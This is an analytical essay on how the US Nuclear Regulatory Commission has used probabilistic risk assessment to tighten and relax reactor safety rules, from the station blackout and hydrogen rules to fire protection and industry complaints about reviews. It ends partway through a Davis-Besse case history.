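The 1984 rule dealt with cases in which the control rods fail to drop and stop the reaction after an ordinary disturbance, such as a turbine trip. Engineers call this an anticipated transient without scram, or ATWS. In February 1983 the automatic shutdown failed twice within four days at the Salem plant in New Jersey, and the operators had to shut the reactor down by hand. Among other things, the NRC's rule required pressurised-water plants to install equipment, independent of the normal shutdown system, to start the backup feedwater pumps and trip the turbine.

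The station blackout rule of 1988 is by far the best documented of the changes that tightened regulation. In a blackout, a plant loses both the grid and its own emergency diesel generators, and has to cool the core with equipment that runs on steam or batteries. The NRC made this a formal safety issue in 1980. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Dark and Dangerous*, the agency took more than a decade to overcome the industry's objections. The rule required each licensee to work out how long its plant had to be able to cope with a blackout, based on how often it lost the grid, how long repairs would take, and the number and reliability of its diesels. Every plant ended up with a required coping time of four or eight hours.

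The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Regulatory Effectiveness of the Station Blackout Rule* later compared the rule's results with the staff's forecasts. The staff had expected the average core damage frequency from blackouts to fall by 2.6 per 100,000 reactor-years, and the report estimated that it fell by 3.2, from 4.2 to 1.0. Licensees modified 72 plants, where the staff had expected 39. They spent $187 million instead of the expected $61.5 million, mostly because many of them bought extra power supplies.

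These figures are less reliable than they appear. The baseline is an estimate from about 1985, while the later numbers come from the licensees' own PRAs of the early 1990s. At eight plants, those PRAs may have understated how often the grid fails by factors of 2 to 39. A later Nuclear Regulatory Commission study, using the agency's own models of 103 plants, nevertheless found that blackout risk was lower than earlier estimates, partly because diesel generators had become more reliable.

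The extra power supplies also make it harder to separate tightening from relaxation. Licensees apparently justified their cost partly by the prospect of being allowed to keep a diesel out of service for longer. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission found that diesels were out for maintenance more than it had expected while reactors were running, and warned that this eroded the benefit of the rule. At a plant that has two diesels and needs one, doubling each diesel's unavailability from 2.5 to 5 per cent quadruples the chance that both are unavailable at once, from 1 in 1,600 to 1 in 400, if their outages are independent.

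The plant-by-plant examinations began in the same year. Their results gave some idea of how much a fix could achieve, and how cheaply. At Monticello in Minnesota, a new procedure for lowering the reactor's pressure during a blackout cut the calculated CDF by 17 per cent. A new diesel at Arkansas Nuclear One cut it by more than 40 per cent at one of the two reactors. But both changes came under the blackout rule. The NRC made owners look for other weaknesses but mostly let them decide whether to make any of the 500 or more possible improvements they listed.

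The maintenance rule of 1991 tightened regulation by requiring licensees to set goals for equipment, monitor whether it met them and act if it didn't. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's Nuclear Maintenance Rule* points out that it did not require new maintenance methods or change how often licensees performed preventive tasks. Under the industry's guidance, licensees used PRA to decide which equipment deserved the most attention. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 1997 the NRC's inspector general asked why risk-informed, performance-based regulation had not yet brought savings or safety improvements.

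Two years later the NRC amended the maintenance rule. The original text said that licensees should consider the overall effect on safety before taking equipment out of service. The amendment requires them to assess and manage the added risk. This is the only clear case in the table of a mandatory tightening based on PRA after the 1995 policy statement.

### The relaxations

The NRC relaxed containment leak tests a few weeks after it published that policy. In the main test, engineers pump air into the whole building and measure how quickly the pressure falls. Plants had done this three times every ten years. The NRC let those with good results do it once every ten years, and later once every 15. Its supporting study found that even one test every 20 years would raise risk imperceptibly, because separate tests of individual valves and seals find most leaks, and a slightly leaky containment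 matters much less than one that bursts.

Rules on outage times set how long a plant may run with a piece of safety equipment out of service. In the most flexible version, which the NRC first allowed in 2007, the licensee calculates the limit from its probabilistic risk assessment. For example, if a plant's core damage frequency (CDF) rises from 20 to 100 in a million per year while a diesel generator is out of service, a fixed limit of three days would add about 0.7 in a million to the chance of core damage. The programme allows an increase of up to 10 in a million, which the plant would reach in 46 days, but it also caps the outage at 30 days, which would add about 6.6 in a million. If the licensee used all 30 days every year, its average CDF would rise by about a third.

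The calculation can lengthen a fixed limit but not shorten it. If the PRA shows that a three-day limit is too long, the licensee keeps the three days, although the amended maintenance rule still requires it to manage the risk. A companion programme lets licensees choose their own test intervals, and its method can in principle shorten an interval as well as lengthen it.

The 2004 equipment rule grew out of the South Texas plant's long effort to avoid special quality checks on unimportant parts. Under the rule, a licensee sorts equipment by whether it is legally classed as safety-related and by how important it is to safety. Safety-related equipment of low importance loses many of the special controls on buying, testing and paperwork, though it still has to work. Other equipment that turns out to be important gets more attention. The licensee must sort whole systems, so it can't pick out only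 the valves that are expensive to maintain. This partly addresses William Travers's worry about cherry picking, but the licensee still chooses which systems to sort.

The NRC relaxed limits on the brittleness of reactor pressure vessels that it had derived from probabilities. Decades of radiation make the steel brittle, and a rush of cold emergency water could crack it. The NRC set the limits in a 1985 rule, and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards said in 2000 that conservative regulations kept vessel failure well below 5 in a million a year. Later research suggested that the limits were stricter than necessary. An alternative rule in 2010 loosened them for plants whose inspections show few enough flaws, though its criterion for cracking, 1 in a million a year, is stricter than the old one.

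The 2023 emergency-planning rule gives small reactors and new designs an alternative to the evacuation planning zone of about ten miles used for large plants. The alternative zone extends only as far as people could receive a dose of 10 millisieverts over four days, taking into account how likely the accidents are. If that distance falls inside the site fence, the NRC requires no dedicated radiation plan for people outside the fence.

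In June 2000, Ashok Thadani, the agency's research director, told the NRC that emergency planning was a separate layer of defence in depth that the agency had meant to keep independent of design questions. The 2023 rule departs from that principle by requiring less emergency planning for a design judged safe enough on paper. If the developer is wrong about its design, the same mistake weakens both the design and the emergency planning.

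### Hydrogen: a relaxation with little safety cost

When fuel overheats, its metal cladding reacts with steam and gives off hydrogen. The original rule of 1978 required designers to assume that up to 5 per cent of the cladding would react, but about 45 per cent did at Three Mile Island a few months later. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Combustible Gas Control in Containment* (2003) describes the agency's response. In the 1980s the agency added protection against much larger releases by having the smallest containments filled with inert gas and others fitted with igniters. It also kept the old rule, and with it the recombiners, which slowly turn hydrogen back into water.

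The recombiners were therefore designed for an accident that produced too little hydrogen to break the containment, and they would be far too slow in one that produced enough. The staff used the results of earlier PRAs to check, for each type of containment, whether the 5 per cent release added to the chance of a large release of radioactivity. They found no contribution during roughly the first 24 hours after core damage began. After that, they argued, the loads would be no worse and the operators would have time to vent the gas.

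The rule dropped the recombiners but kept the inert gas, the igniters and the requirement to keep the containment air well mixed. The NRC also rejected a request from a petitioner, Bob Christie, to abolish the mixing requirement and the hydrogen and oxygen monitors. The NRC kept the monitors but no longer required them to meet the highest equipment standard. That standard was never in the hydrogen rule itself, and Mary Drouin of the research staff had told the June 2000 meeting that it came from related regulations and guidance.

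A manufacturer objected to the change in monitors, warning that radiation and airborne particles could disable commercial-grade instruments and that they were less likely to work in more severe accidents. The agency replied that monitors still had to function in accident conditions, and that any loss of reliability would matter little because they did not trigger protective equipment. It added that the existing top-grade monitors had a limited range, so a cheaper one might be better.

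The Nuclear Information and Resource Service, the only citizen group among the 14 commenters, said the changes served the licensees' financial interests. It also argued that weakening defence in depth was unreasonable because the NRC had no adequate non-destructive tool for ruling out voids, badly installed steel reinforcement or poor concrete in containment walls. The NRC answered that it had several checks on construction quality and that the group had offered no technical evidence. The two sides did not necessarily disagree about the money, since the NRC openly described the rule as a way to reduce burden. The Advisory Committee also backed the rule, and its chairman, Mario Bonaca, wrote that it should be approved.

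The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Regulatory Analysis for 50.44* concluded that the changes either did not increase risk or increased it only slightly. It also confirms that a relaxation does not have to meet the backfit rule or pass the safety-goal test. The agency did have to show that protection would remain adequate and that the savings were large enough to justify acting. Riccio's complaint that relaxations met no standard is therefore wrong for rules as well as for individual applications.

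The argument is weakest for slow accidents. In containments filled with inert gas, radiation can split water and produce enough oxygen over several days for hydrogen to burn. The staff argued that keeping recombiners there cost more than it was worth, without claiming that they were useless. They relied partly on licensees' voluntary accident guidelines to cover the period after 24 hours. As Thadani had pointed out, large early release frequency (LERF) excludes such late releases.

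French regulators took a different approach to hydrogen in 2001, ordering the national utility to install about 40 passive recombiners, which need no electricity, in each pressurised-water reactor. Together, the recombiners in each reactor had enough capacity for a severe accident. The American staff attributed the difference to methods of analysis and standards for containment performance. France's decision is a good argument that the United States could have required more, but it does not justify the old recombiners.

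Hydrogen exploded at Fukushima in 2011 after leaking from the containments into the surrounding buildings. Older electric recombiners would not have prevented this, because they were far too small and the plant had no power to run them. When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2020) returned to the subject, it again cited the studies behind the 2003 rule, and newer work on severe accidents.

It is more troubling that the one tightening in the original package never became a rule. The staff had found that the igniters would lose power in a station blackout, when two types of containment would need them most. In 2001 they moved this problem out of the rulemaking and into a separate study of costs and benefits. Without it, the answer would be the same for all plants, so the staff could delete the recombiner requirement instead of offering an optional alternative. The citizen group asked the NRC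 to put the igniter requirement back, but the agency refused, saying that the study was proceeding independently. The NRC wrote the relaxation for licensees into its regulations, but it closed the igniter issue after the affected licensees eventually promised to provide backup power.

### Fire protection: a case that cut both ways

In March 1975 a worker checking for air leaks with a candle at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to the insulation around some cables. The fire burned for about seven hours and knocked out much of the emergency cooling equipment for one reactor. Five years later the NRC adopted fixed rules to make sure one way of shutting down would survive any fire. Where the cables for two redundant systems shared an area, licensees could put a three-hour fire barrier between them. If they had detectors and automatic sprinklers, they could instead use a one-hour barrier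 or leave 20 feet of space with nothing flammable in it.

Many older plants could not easily meet these rules. Some obtained exemptions, some relied on barrier material that later failed fire tests, and some planned to have workers operate valves by hand, which the NRC had not approved. In 2004 the agency offered an alternative based on NFPA 805, a standard from the National Fire Protection Association.

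A licensee that takes this route normally builds a fire PRA and goes through the plant area by area, listing every place where the plant departs from the fixed rules. The licensee can fix each departure, or leave it in place after calculating the added risk and showing that the increase is small and that enough defence in depth and safety margin remain. The increase is measured against a hypothetical plant that complies with the fixed rules, so a licensee can't claim credit simply for having been in violation before.

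In an example with invented figures, two rooms each contain cables for two redundant pumps, run 12 feet apart, and a fire damages both sets once in 10,000 years. In the first room, the remaining equipment then fails to cool the core one time in 200, so the departure adds 5 in 10 million a year to the core damage frequency. In the second room, the fire also reaches cables for the remaining equipment, which then fails one time in five, so the departure adds 2 in 100,000 a year. The old rule treats the rooms alike. Under NFPA 805, the licensee can leave the first room as it is but would normally have to fix the second.

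If it does, the added fire risk from the two rooms together falls by about 98 per cent. The fire risk is still 5 in 10 million higher than if the licensee had obeyed the 1980 rule in both rooms.

Some of the modifications were large. At Oconee in South Carolina, Duke Energy built a separate system of pumps and power supplies that could cool all three reactors if a fire or another disaster disabled the normal equipment. The NRC had made the project a condition of the licence, and when Duke missed the deadline, the agency set a new one by order in 2013. A licensee can also count the safety benefit of such an addition against the departures it leaves in place. This is close to the balanced package that the NRC could not impose under the backfit rule.

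While licensees were preparing to switch to NFPA 805, the NRC generally agreed not to penalise existing violations, provided that the licensees had temporary measures in place. A plant that had relied on fire patrols since the early 1990s would therefore rely on them for more years. Critics could fairly argue that the NRC should have enforced its old rule. Given that it hadn't, NFPA 805 probably made many plants safer than they were, while formally allowing less protection than the law had required since 1980.

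### A relaxation the NRC dropped, and upgrades it did not require

The relaxation that would have had the widest effects never took force. It would have loosened the design-basis requirement that plants survive a sudden break of the largest cooling pipe. Ralph Beedle of the Nuclear Energy Institute told the NRC in June 2000 that this requirement also determined a number of everyday operating rules. The staff were then considering three ways to loosen it: assuming a smaller break, using more realistic calculations, or accepting somewhat more damage to the fuel. The research manager Thomas King told the commissioners that "we are not considering accepting core melts" after the trade press misread the third option.

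In 2005 the NRC proposed a rule that set the dividing line at a smaller break. The strict assumptions would still apply to breaks below that size. A plant would still have to cope with larger breaks, but its licensee could use more realistic assumptions and count on ordinary equipment. The staff withdrew the draft for further work after Fukushima, and the agency formally gave up the project in 2016. That outcome counts against any claim that the NRC grants whatever relaxation a PRA can support.

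Riccio had argued at the June 2000 meeting that the industry was targeting rules that mattered. He said a 1993 NRC review had found that each of the industry's four main targets contributed substantially to safety. The hydrogen rule suggests that such a review doesn't settle much, because a rule can be important overall and still contain a requirement that does almost nothing. That rule was important because of its provisions for inert gas and igniters, and the NRC kept both.

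The Fukushima accident led to a large tightening of requirements. In 2012 the NRC ordered every plant to acquire extra portable pumps, generators and other equipment, mainly on grounds of defence in depth. It also told licensees to recalculate the floods and earthquakes their sites might face, and many of the new estimates exceeded those designers had used decades earlier. In 2016 the staff drafted a permanent rule that would have required licensees to protect the new equipment against the recalculated hazards.

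The commissioners voted three to two in January 2019 to remove that requirement. Jeff Baran, one of the dissenters, objected that plants could keep preparing for outdated hazards even though the NRC had made them calculate the current ones. The majority answered that the agency could still deal with each plant separately under the backfit rule, and that many licensees had already taken the new figures into account voluntarily.

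Their position is consistent with the law, but it means that a licensee can use a new calculation to get a requirement relaxed more easily than the regulator can use one to require an upgrade.

### Were the two uses of PRA only separated by time?

The Advisory Committee's explanation was that regulators first used PRA to add requirements, because the early studies exposed serious gaps, and turned to removing unnecessary ones once the method matured. Its examples of added requirements were the rules on ATWS and station blackout and an earlier requirement to start the backup feedwater pumps automatically. The committee thought this sequence made burden reduction look like the main purpose when it was not. It wrote this in 2000, so its explanation can be tested against more than two decades of later actions.

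| Period | Tightenings | Relaxations | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 to the policy statement of August 1995 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| After the policy statement, to 2023 | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The count since 1984 is six tightenings and six relaxations. The committee was therefore right about the past, and a critic who starts counting in 1995 leaves out nearly all the tightenings. But the committee also said that a mature PRA could identify further safety improvements as well as unnecessary burdens. If the NRC had continued to use PRA for both purposes, new tightenings should have appeared alongside the relaxations. Only one did, in 1999, before the committee wrote its letter. Since then, the main use of PRA in rulemaking has been to reduce burdens. Counting the promise on igniters and the post-Fukushima rule would raise the later tightenings to three, still half the number of relaxations.

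Some reasons for this have little to do with a wish to deregulate. Regulators may have found the biggest gaps first. The blackout rule had to pass the backfit test too, and it passed because the expected benefit was so large. After plants had bought their generators, closing few of the remaining gaps would have brought as much benefit. The record also covers relaxations more completely than improvements. A licensee needs the NRC's permission to drop a requirement, but usually not to reroute a pipe or write a better procedure, so many improvements never appear in it.

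Neither reason fully explains how the NRC handled the igniters. A PRA showed a gap that the staff considered significant, at the same time and in the same regulation as the relaxations, yet the NRC handled it separately and in the end imposed no requirement. This fits Riccio's view that risk-informed regulation only relaxes requirements better than the committee's view that it relaxes and tightens them at different times.

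A count of these changes doesn't measure their effect on safety. The blackout rule lowered the average core damage frequency by 3.2 in 100,000 a year. In a fleet of 100 reactors, that prevents one core-damage accident about every 310 years. A relaxation that added 1 in a million a year at half of those reactors would cause one every 20,000 years, so it would take 64 such relaxations to cancel the rule's benefit. But the NRC normally considers increases of up to 1 in 100,000 a year, and three relaxations of that size would undo nearly all of the improvement at an average plant.

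The totals also depend on how one groups the changes into rows. The row on outage times and test intervals covers many separate permissions at many plants, while the hydrogen rule has its own row. Mandatory rules apply to every plant, but optional rules apply only to plants that adopt them. The effects do not share a unit. Longer leak-test intervals leave the CDF unchanged and affect only how much radioactivity escapes after core damage. A smaller emergency zone changes neither the CDF nor the amount of radioactivity released, but it may change how many people are still nearby when the release begins.

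## Time, cost and take-up: the industry's complaint tested

An optional relaxation has no effect until a licensee adopts it, and for about a decade hardly any adopted the most ambitious ones. The industry mostly blames the NRC. It says the agency reviews risk-informed applications too slowly, accepts PRA more readily as a reason to add requirements than to remove them, and makes plants spend money on compliance that does little for safety. The dates largely support the claim about slow reviews. The claim about PRA is at best half right, and the industry did little to support the one proposal that would have tied relaxations to improvements.

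The Nuclear Energy Institute (2016) made the claims together in a letter to the NRC's chairman that August. The institute said NRC staff had held up a pilot application for flexible outage times for "almost four years", partly by reopening questions they had already settled. It objected to new requirements that the staff justified with qualitative arguments when a good quantitative analysis did not support them. It also said that two labour-intensive inspections, of plant design and fire protection, had produced few findings above very low safety significance.

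The following May, the NRC's commissioners scheduled a three-hour public session, *Briefing on Risk-Informed Regulation* (2017), with the chief nuclear officers of Southern Nuclear and Duke Energy on the industry panel. The industry kept complaining, and by July 2025 the Nuclear Energy Institute wanted the NRC to decide on licences for new reactors within 12 to 18 months and to eliminate "low value work" from its oversight of plants.

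### How long the relaxations took

Joseph Giitter, who ran the NRC's reactor risk assessment division, acknowledged in February 2015 that progress had been slow. He said that the staff had been "slowly moving" towards a more risk-informed approach for nearly 20 years, and that many regulations still took no account of risk (NRC, *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Reliability and PRA Subcommittee Meeting*, 2015).

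| Relaxation | NRC action | First use | Later history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipe-break rule | Commissioners ordered it in 2003; NRC proposed it in 2005 | None | NRC dropped it in 2016 |
| Equipment rule | Adopted in 2004 | Vogtle, Georgia, 2014 | Dozens of reactors have approval |
| Flexible outage times | First allowed in 2007 | South Texas, 2007; Vogtle followed in 2017 | Dozens of reactors have approval |
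| Licensee-chosen test intervals | First allowed in 2006 | Limerick, Pennsylvania, 2006 | Most of the fleet uses them |

Work on the pipe-break rule ended without result after 13 years, and the industry still remembers it. *Use of Risk Insights to Enhance Safety, Flexibility & Efficiency*, Jennifer Uhle's 2025 presentation for the Nuclear Energy Institute, lists "Risk-informed LOCA?" among the programmes that give plants flexibility. A LOCA is a loss-of-coolant accident, such as a pipe break. It is the only item on the list with a question mark.

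The NRC was only partly responsible for the other delays. Ten years passed between the equipment rule and its first use, but Vogtle did not apply until 2012, and the NRC's review took only a little more than two of those years. The agency was responsible for much more of the delay to flexible outage times. Vogtle applied for those in 2012 too, and the NRC took nearly five years to approve them.

The NRC staff had a serious reason for reopening that programme. The standard template that plants were meant to copy let a licensee calculate its own time limit even when a whole safety function was unavailable, for example because both of a plant's redundant pumps were out of service. The staff suspended the template in late 2016, and the version they approved two years later removed that option. A licensee could reasonably complain that the NRC should have noticed the problem before it approved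 the first template.

The industry's broader figures are less useful. The Nuclear Energy Institute's 2023 article *Is the NRC Ready to Meet the Moment?* claimed that nearly all NRC reviews had at least doubled in duration as the agency did more of them. It drew on licence renewals and power increases and admitted that its data were "somewhat dated". Later applications may also have been harder to review. Its best evidence was that second licence renewals were using 50 per cent more resources than first renewals, although they covered only a fraction of the same programmes.

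The 2016 letter contains another example that has little to do with PRA. The NRC took 71 months to review one company's application for a permit to use a site for new reactors, and charged 50 per cent more for the review than the company had spent preparing the application. If the agency was also slow with applications that did not depend on PRA, its slowness with those that did is poor evidence that it was hostile to PRA.

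### Why reviewers kept asking the same questions

Before a licensee uses its PRA in an application, a team of outside engineers checks the model against a national standard and lists its shortcomings. The licensee then has to resolve these findings or explain why they don't matter. In *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Reliability and PRA Subcommittee* (2015), the NRC's transcript of an October meeting, Ray Fine, who supervised PRA work at the utility FirstEnergy, complained of giving the same finding in four applications to four different reviewers. He called it "a tremendous waste of money and effort". He argued that if he corrected a shortcoming to meet the standard, the model should be good enough for any application.

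Victoria Anderson of the Nuclear Energy Institute said the problem had become obvious during the switch to NFPA 805, the risk-informed fire programme, when licensees followed the NRC's guide on PRA quality but the staff asked questions that went beyond it.

Stephen Dinsmore, an NRC reviewer, explained that they might because the licensee chose its own review team and the NRC might not see the results until ten years later. In a recent case, the résumé of the team's supposed expert on human error had only one line about the subject. That matters because estimates of human error can determine the answer, as they did in the earlier pump example.

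Giitter proposed that the NRC certify a plant's whole PRA once, so that the licensee could use it in later applications with little further review. Fine objected to this too. He thought reviewers would keep second-guessing each other, and that certification would take more of his money and staff time. He said other licensees liked the idea because they had only just begun building their models, whereas he had nearly finished his. Although the industry disliked repeated reviews, licensees therefore disagreed about whether to pay to avoid them.

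### What it costs to qualify

Even a fast regulator would have had trouble attracting applicants in the early years. In June 2000, Ralph Beedle of the Nuclear Energy Institute said the industry was in "a wait-and-see mode" over the price of better PRAs.

The costs were clearer by October 2015, when Robert Rishel of Duke Energy, speaking for the owners of boiling water reactors, told an NRC meeting that his company budgeted about $1 million for a PRA update. One small change to a plant could require six to nine months of work on its fire model, because analysts had to trace cables and write new fire scenarios. Reviewing a fire PRA took six or seven people three to four weeks each, and half of them were typically contractors because so few utility engineers were qualified. The NRC's staff estimated that upgrading the PRAs of every operating plant, and maintaining them for the rest of the plants'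 lives, would cost more than $700 million. That was roughly $7 million for each of the fleet's 100 or so reactors.

A hypothetical case shows how the cost of the PRA, the length of the review and the plant's remaining life interact. A licensee spends $5 million to upgrade its PRA and $300,000 a year to maintain it. It saves $1 million a year once the NRC approves its application. The table gives its net gain over the rest of the plant's life, ignoring interest.

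| Years left to run | NRC approves after one year | NRC approves after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Gains $8 million | Gains $4 million |
| 10 | Gains $1 million | Loses $3 million |
| 5 | Loses $2.5 million | Loses $6.5 million |

A plant with 20 years left to run should apply however slow the NRC's review is, and one with five years left should not apply even if the review is quick. Delay changes the decision only for plants in between. But licensees seldom know how long their plants will run, and they did not know how long a review would take until another licensee had been through one.

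Cheap natural gas made the first uncertainty worse by pushing down electricity prices after 2008, and it helped close several reactors. Rishel said in 2015 that some owners were expanding their use of PRA while others were "actually retrenching", largely because of economics. Cheap gas cannot explain the earlier reluctance, because gas was expensive for most of 2004 to 2008, when no plant was using the equipment rule.

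The cost of PRA is a better explanation for those years. Licensees generally needed a less elaborate model to choose their own test intervals than to use flexible outage times, and the test-interval programme spread much sooner. Rishel also said that the perceived balance of cost and benefit was holding back the equipment rule. Well before the NRC approved Vogtle's application, he expected about eight licensees of boiling water reactors to apply for flexible outage times by 2018. By then many plants had paid for fire PRAs to adopt NFPA 805. The NRC's approval of a pilot and the models that licensees had built for another purpose therefore probably both contributed to the later growth in take-up.

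### Does the NRC resist PRA when it favours less regulation?

The second claim is wrong in its simplest form, because since 1995 the NRC has used PRA to relax its general rules far more often than to tighten them. In 2016 the Nuclear Energy Institute complained more narrowly that NRC staff set PRA aside when it counted against a new requirement. It said staff too often treated the backfit rule as "an obstacle to be overcome", by relying on qualitative benefits or by presenting a new interpretation of an old rule as a matter of compliance, which needs no cost-benefit test.

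This was partly true. After Fukushima, the staff recommended that 31 reactors fit filters to the vents that would relieve containment pressure in an accident. The calculated benefits were less than the cost, so the staff relied on defence in depth and other qualitative arguments. The commissioners never required the filters, and in March 2015 they told the staff to use qualitative factors only in limited cases, when quantitative analysis was not possible or practical. The staff were sometimes willing to add requirements without much support from PRA, but the commissioners mostly refused.

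Minor violations are a better example for the industry. An inspection finding normally gets a green grade, meaning very low safety significance, if it added less than 1 in a million a year to the plant's CDF. The NRC uses the same limit to judge whether the added risk from a proposed relaxation is very small. Suppose a licensee discovers that a cable support does not meet its specification, and that the defect adds 1 in 10 million a year. The NRC would have considered that increase very small if the licensee had asked in advance to use the weaker support. Because the licensee installed it without permission, it must replace the support or apply for a change to its licensing basis, and either could cost far more than the safety benefit is worth.

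The NRC therefore let a low calculated risk reduce its own response to a violation, but not the licensee's duty to correct it. In 2016 the institute asked for a process to close out issues with little or no effect on safety. Giitter had said the previous October that his office was working on handling such issues more efficiently. Roughly five years later, the industry had much of what it had asked for. In 2020 the NRC began letting inspectors drop an issue of very low significance if they could not readily establish whether the plant's licensing basis covered it. The next year it introduced a quicker review for licensees seeking relief from requirements with minimal safety value.

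The institute's evidence about inspections is weaker than it looks. An inspection that finds few serious problems may be a waste of time, or it may have prompted licensees to fix serious problems before the inspectors arrived. Anyone who distrusts the risk calculations used to grade findings will also distrust the count of minor ones. Complying with low-risk requirements does cost plants money, but the 2016 letter gives no figure to show whether the expense is large.

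### The proposal that would have tied relaxations to improvements

In 2011 the NRC set up a task force under one of its commissioners, George Apostolakis, to work out how it should regulate in 10 to 15 years. In April 2012 the task force published a proposed Risk Management Regulatory Framework, under which every plant would have an up-to-date PRA and a licensing basis that depended on its own risks. That could have exposed gaps in the rules as well as unnecessary requirements.

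The staff also developed a voluntary version. A licensee that upgraded its PRA could choose changes or compliance problems that the PRA showed were low-risk, and depart from the fixed requirements for them. In return, it would have to deal with every known weakness at the plant that met the NRC's criteria. It would have to look for weaknesses only in the PRA that it needed for its own proposals. This was close to the balanced package that William Travers, the former head of the NRC's staff, had wanted in 1998.

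In February 2015 Giitter told the NRC meeting that there might be "no better time" for such a change. But Michael Tschiltz of the Nuclear Energy Institute said the general view was that the regulatory framework didn't need revamping, and that nobody had identified a utility that would use the new one. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists also doubted that the voluntary version would work. He said the industry was clearly "not going to want to go on a hunt" for weaknesses that it would have to pay to fix, so only a mandatory version could succeed.

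By October the staff had given up on both versions. They rejected the mandatory one because of its $700 million cost, and some of them doubted that it would satisfy the backfit rule. Three outside commenters had shown some interest in the voluntary one, but all three wanted more detail before they could judge its costs and benefits. The Nuclear Energy Institute advised the staff not to present it to the commissioners without those details. But the staff felt they could not spend money working out the details until the commissioners approved the idea.

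John Stetkar, who chaired the NRC advisory subcommittee, thought the staff had abandoned the voluntary version too easily. A few utilities had built PRAs in the 1980s, when neither the rest of the industry nor the NRC much wanted them, and he saw no reason to wait for everyone to agree this time. Giitter said he needed at least one utility willing to try it. He also feared that the commission would reject a half-finished plan and rule out the idea permanently. In March 2016 the commissioners accepted the staff's recommendation to keep the existing framework.

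Lyman had predicted the outcome, though that does not prove he was right about the motive. The staff had not decided which rules licensees could depart from, how good a PRA had to be, or what counted as a weakness, and these details were important. The industry's critics had not pushed for the plan either. The Union of Concerned Scientists submitted no formal comments, and an NRC official remarked that the group seemed "to have lost interest". But the industry did not want every large relaxation to be gradual. At the same October meeting, the owners of pressurised water reactors asked the NRC to finish the pipe-break rule.

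Licensees were much keener to get credit for improvements they had already made. Fine wanted his PRA to count the portable pumps and generators that plants had bought after Fukushima, and he said the benefits were "huge". Counting them might let him take a plant's diesel generator out of service for 14 days with a portable one as backup. Some people in the industry objected that the equipment was meant only for emergencies. Fine replied that any use must not undermine its original purpose, and Rishel argued that workers who used it regularly would know how to operate it in an accident. Both points are reasonable, but crediting the equipment would still mean that an earlier tightening helped justify a later relaxation, as happened with the extra power supplies that plants bought under the station blackout rule.

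In her 2025 presentation, Uhle gave the industry's case that PRA has led to both tighter and looser requirements. She credited NRC rules on shutdown failures, station blackout and post-Fukushima equipment with closing gaps left by deterministic requirements. She also argued that relaxations can improve safety, because flexible outage times avoid unnecessary shutdowns and the equipment rule lets a plant buy some replacement parts in days instead of months. However, the NRC imposed all three of the tighter requirements she cited, and the industry resisted the blackout rule for years.

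### The industry's objection to numerical limits

The industry was also selective about which numbers it wanted the NRC to use. In 2000 Beedle accepted limits on the risk added by a change, but not on a plant's total risk.

He had a good practical argument that a strict ceiling on CDF would punish licensees for making their PRAs more complete. Suppose the NRC set the ceiling at 1 in 10,000 a year, and a plant's CDF was calculated as 6 in 100,000 using a PRA that did not cover earthquakes. If the licensee then added an earthquake model that contributed another 5 in 100,000, the new total of 1.1 in 10,000 would exceed the ceiling although nothing at the plant had changed. Rishel raised a similar worry in 2015, saying that new earthquake models might "artificially" inflate a plant's calculated risk and harm its applications.

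But a binding ceiling would also have let the NRC demand improvements at the riskiest plants without showing each time that they were worth their cost. Without one, a high CDF makes it harder for a licensee to obtain relaxations but does not by itself require the licensee to fix anything.

By 2025 the Nuclear Energy Institute was asking the NRC to set "clear probability thresholds" for the events and hazards that designers of new reactors must consider. This does not strictly contradict Beedle, because a cut-off for individual events in a new design is different from a cap on the total risk of an existing plant. Still, the industry was now asking for a number that would limit requirements, after opposing one that could have created them.

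### How relaxation can be both slow and one-sided

The industry complains mainly that too few relaxations get through and that they take too long, while the watchdogs complain that too few improvements come with them. Suppose 50 plants could each make the five profitable relaxations and five unprofitable improvements described earlier. PRA work is so expensive, and the reviews so slow, that only ten apply. Each of the ten makes all the relaxations and none of the improvements, which raises its CDF by 2.5 in a million a year. Across the ten plants, that adds one core-damage accident about every 40,000 years.

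The NRC then speeds up its reviews, and all 50 plants apply. The industry now has far less to complain about, but the added risk is five times as great, or one extra accident every 8,000 years, and there are still no safety improvements. The added risk is small in both cases, and voluntary improvements could cancel it out. Faster reviews might also free engineers to work on more important problems, though the faster process would not require them to.

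High costs also affect which relaxations licensees request. If the PRA work costs millions of dollars, a licensee will start with the rules that are most expensive to follow, as the watchdogs predicted. Some of those rules may do very little for safety, and others may be expensive because they require substantial protection. Delay and expense discouraged applications to relax both kinds of rules, so they limited the total amount of relaxation without making it more balanced.

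## Case histories: Davis-Besse and Fort Calhoun

In November 2001 the NRC let the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio run seven weeks past a safety deadline, partly because the calculated risk was low enough. In October 2010 it used the same kind of calculation to require better flood defences at the Fort Calhoun reactor in Nebraska, over the owner's objections. David Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists condemned the Davis-Besse decision, which he blamed on flawed risk studies, but called the Fort Calhoun decision "a stellar example" of the NRC protecting the public.

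### Seven more weeks at Davis-Besse

The vessel head is the heavy steel lid of a reactor. At Davis-Besse, on Lake Erie, it was six inches thick, and 69 tubes called nozzles passed through it, most of them for the rods that control the reaction. The hot water inside the vessel is under great pressure and contains boric acid. In spring 2001 the licensee of the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks around the circumference of several nozzles. A lengthwise crack causes a leak, but a crack most of the way around can break the nozzle and let the pressure shoot it out of the head, leaving a hole a few inches wide.

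According to *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's auditors, then called the General Accounting Office (GAO), the NRC and the industry next ranked the country's 69 pressurised water reactors by how closely their operating time and temperature matched Oconee's. Davis-Besse was one of 12 that already had cracks or were highly susceptible to them. In August the NRC asked the licensees of those reactors to inspect the nozzles by 31 December, which meant shutting down, or to explain why it was safe to wait.

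FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, wanted to wait for a refuelling shutdown at the end of March 2002. The NRC had no guidance on when to order a plant to shut down, so its staff borrowed Regulatory Guide 1.174, which set five conditions for relaxing a licence. In mid-September they concluded that Davis-Besse met only the first condition, compliance with the regulations. It failed on defence in depth, safety margins and monitoring because the inspection rules did not require anyone to remove the insulation above the head, so nobody could be sure of seeing every nozzle. It failed on added risk because the estimated increase was close to an unacceptable level and very uncertain. Later that autumn the staff decided that the plant probably failed the first condition too.

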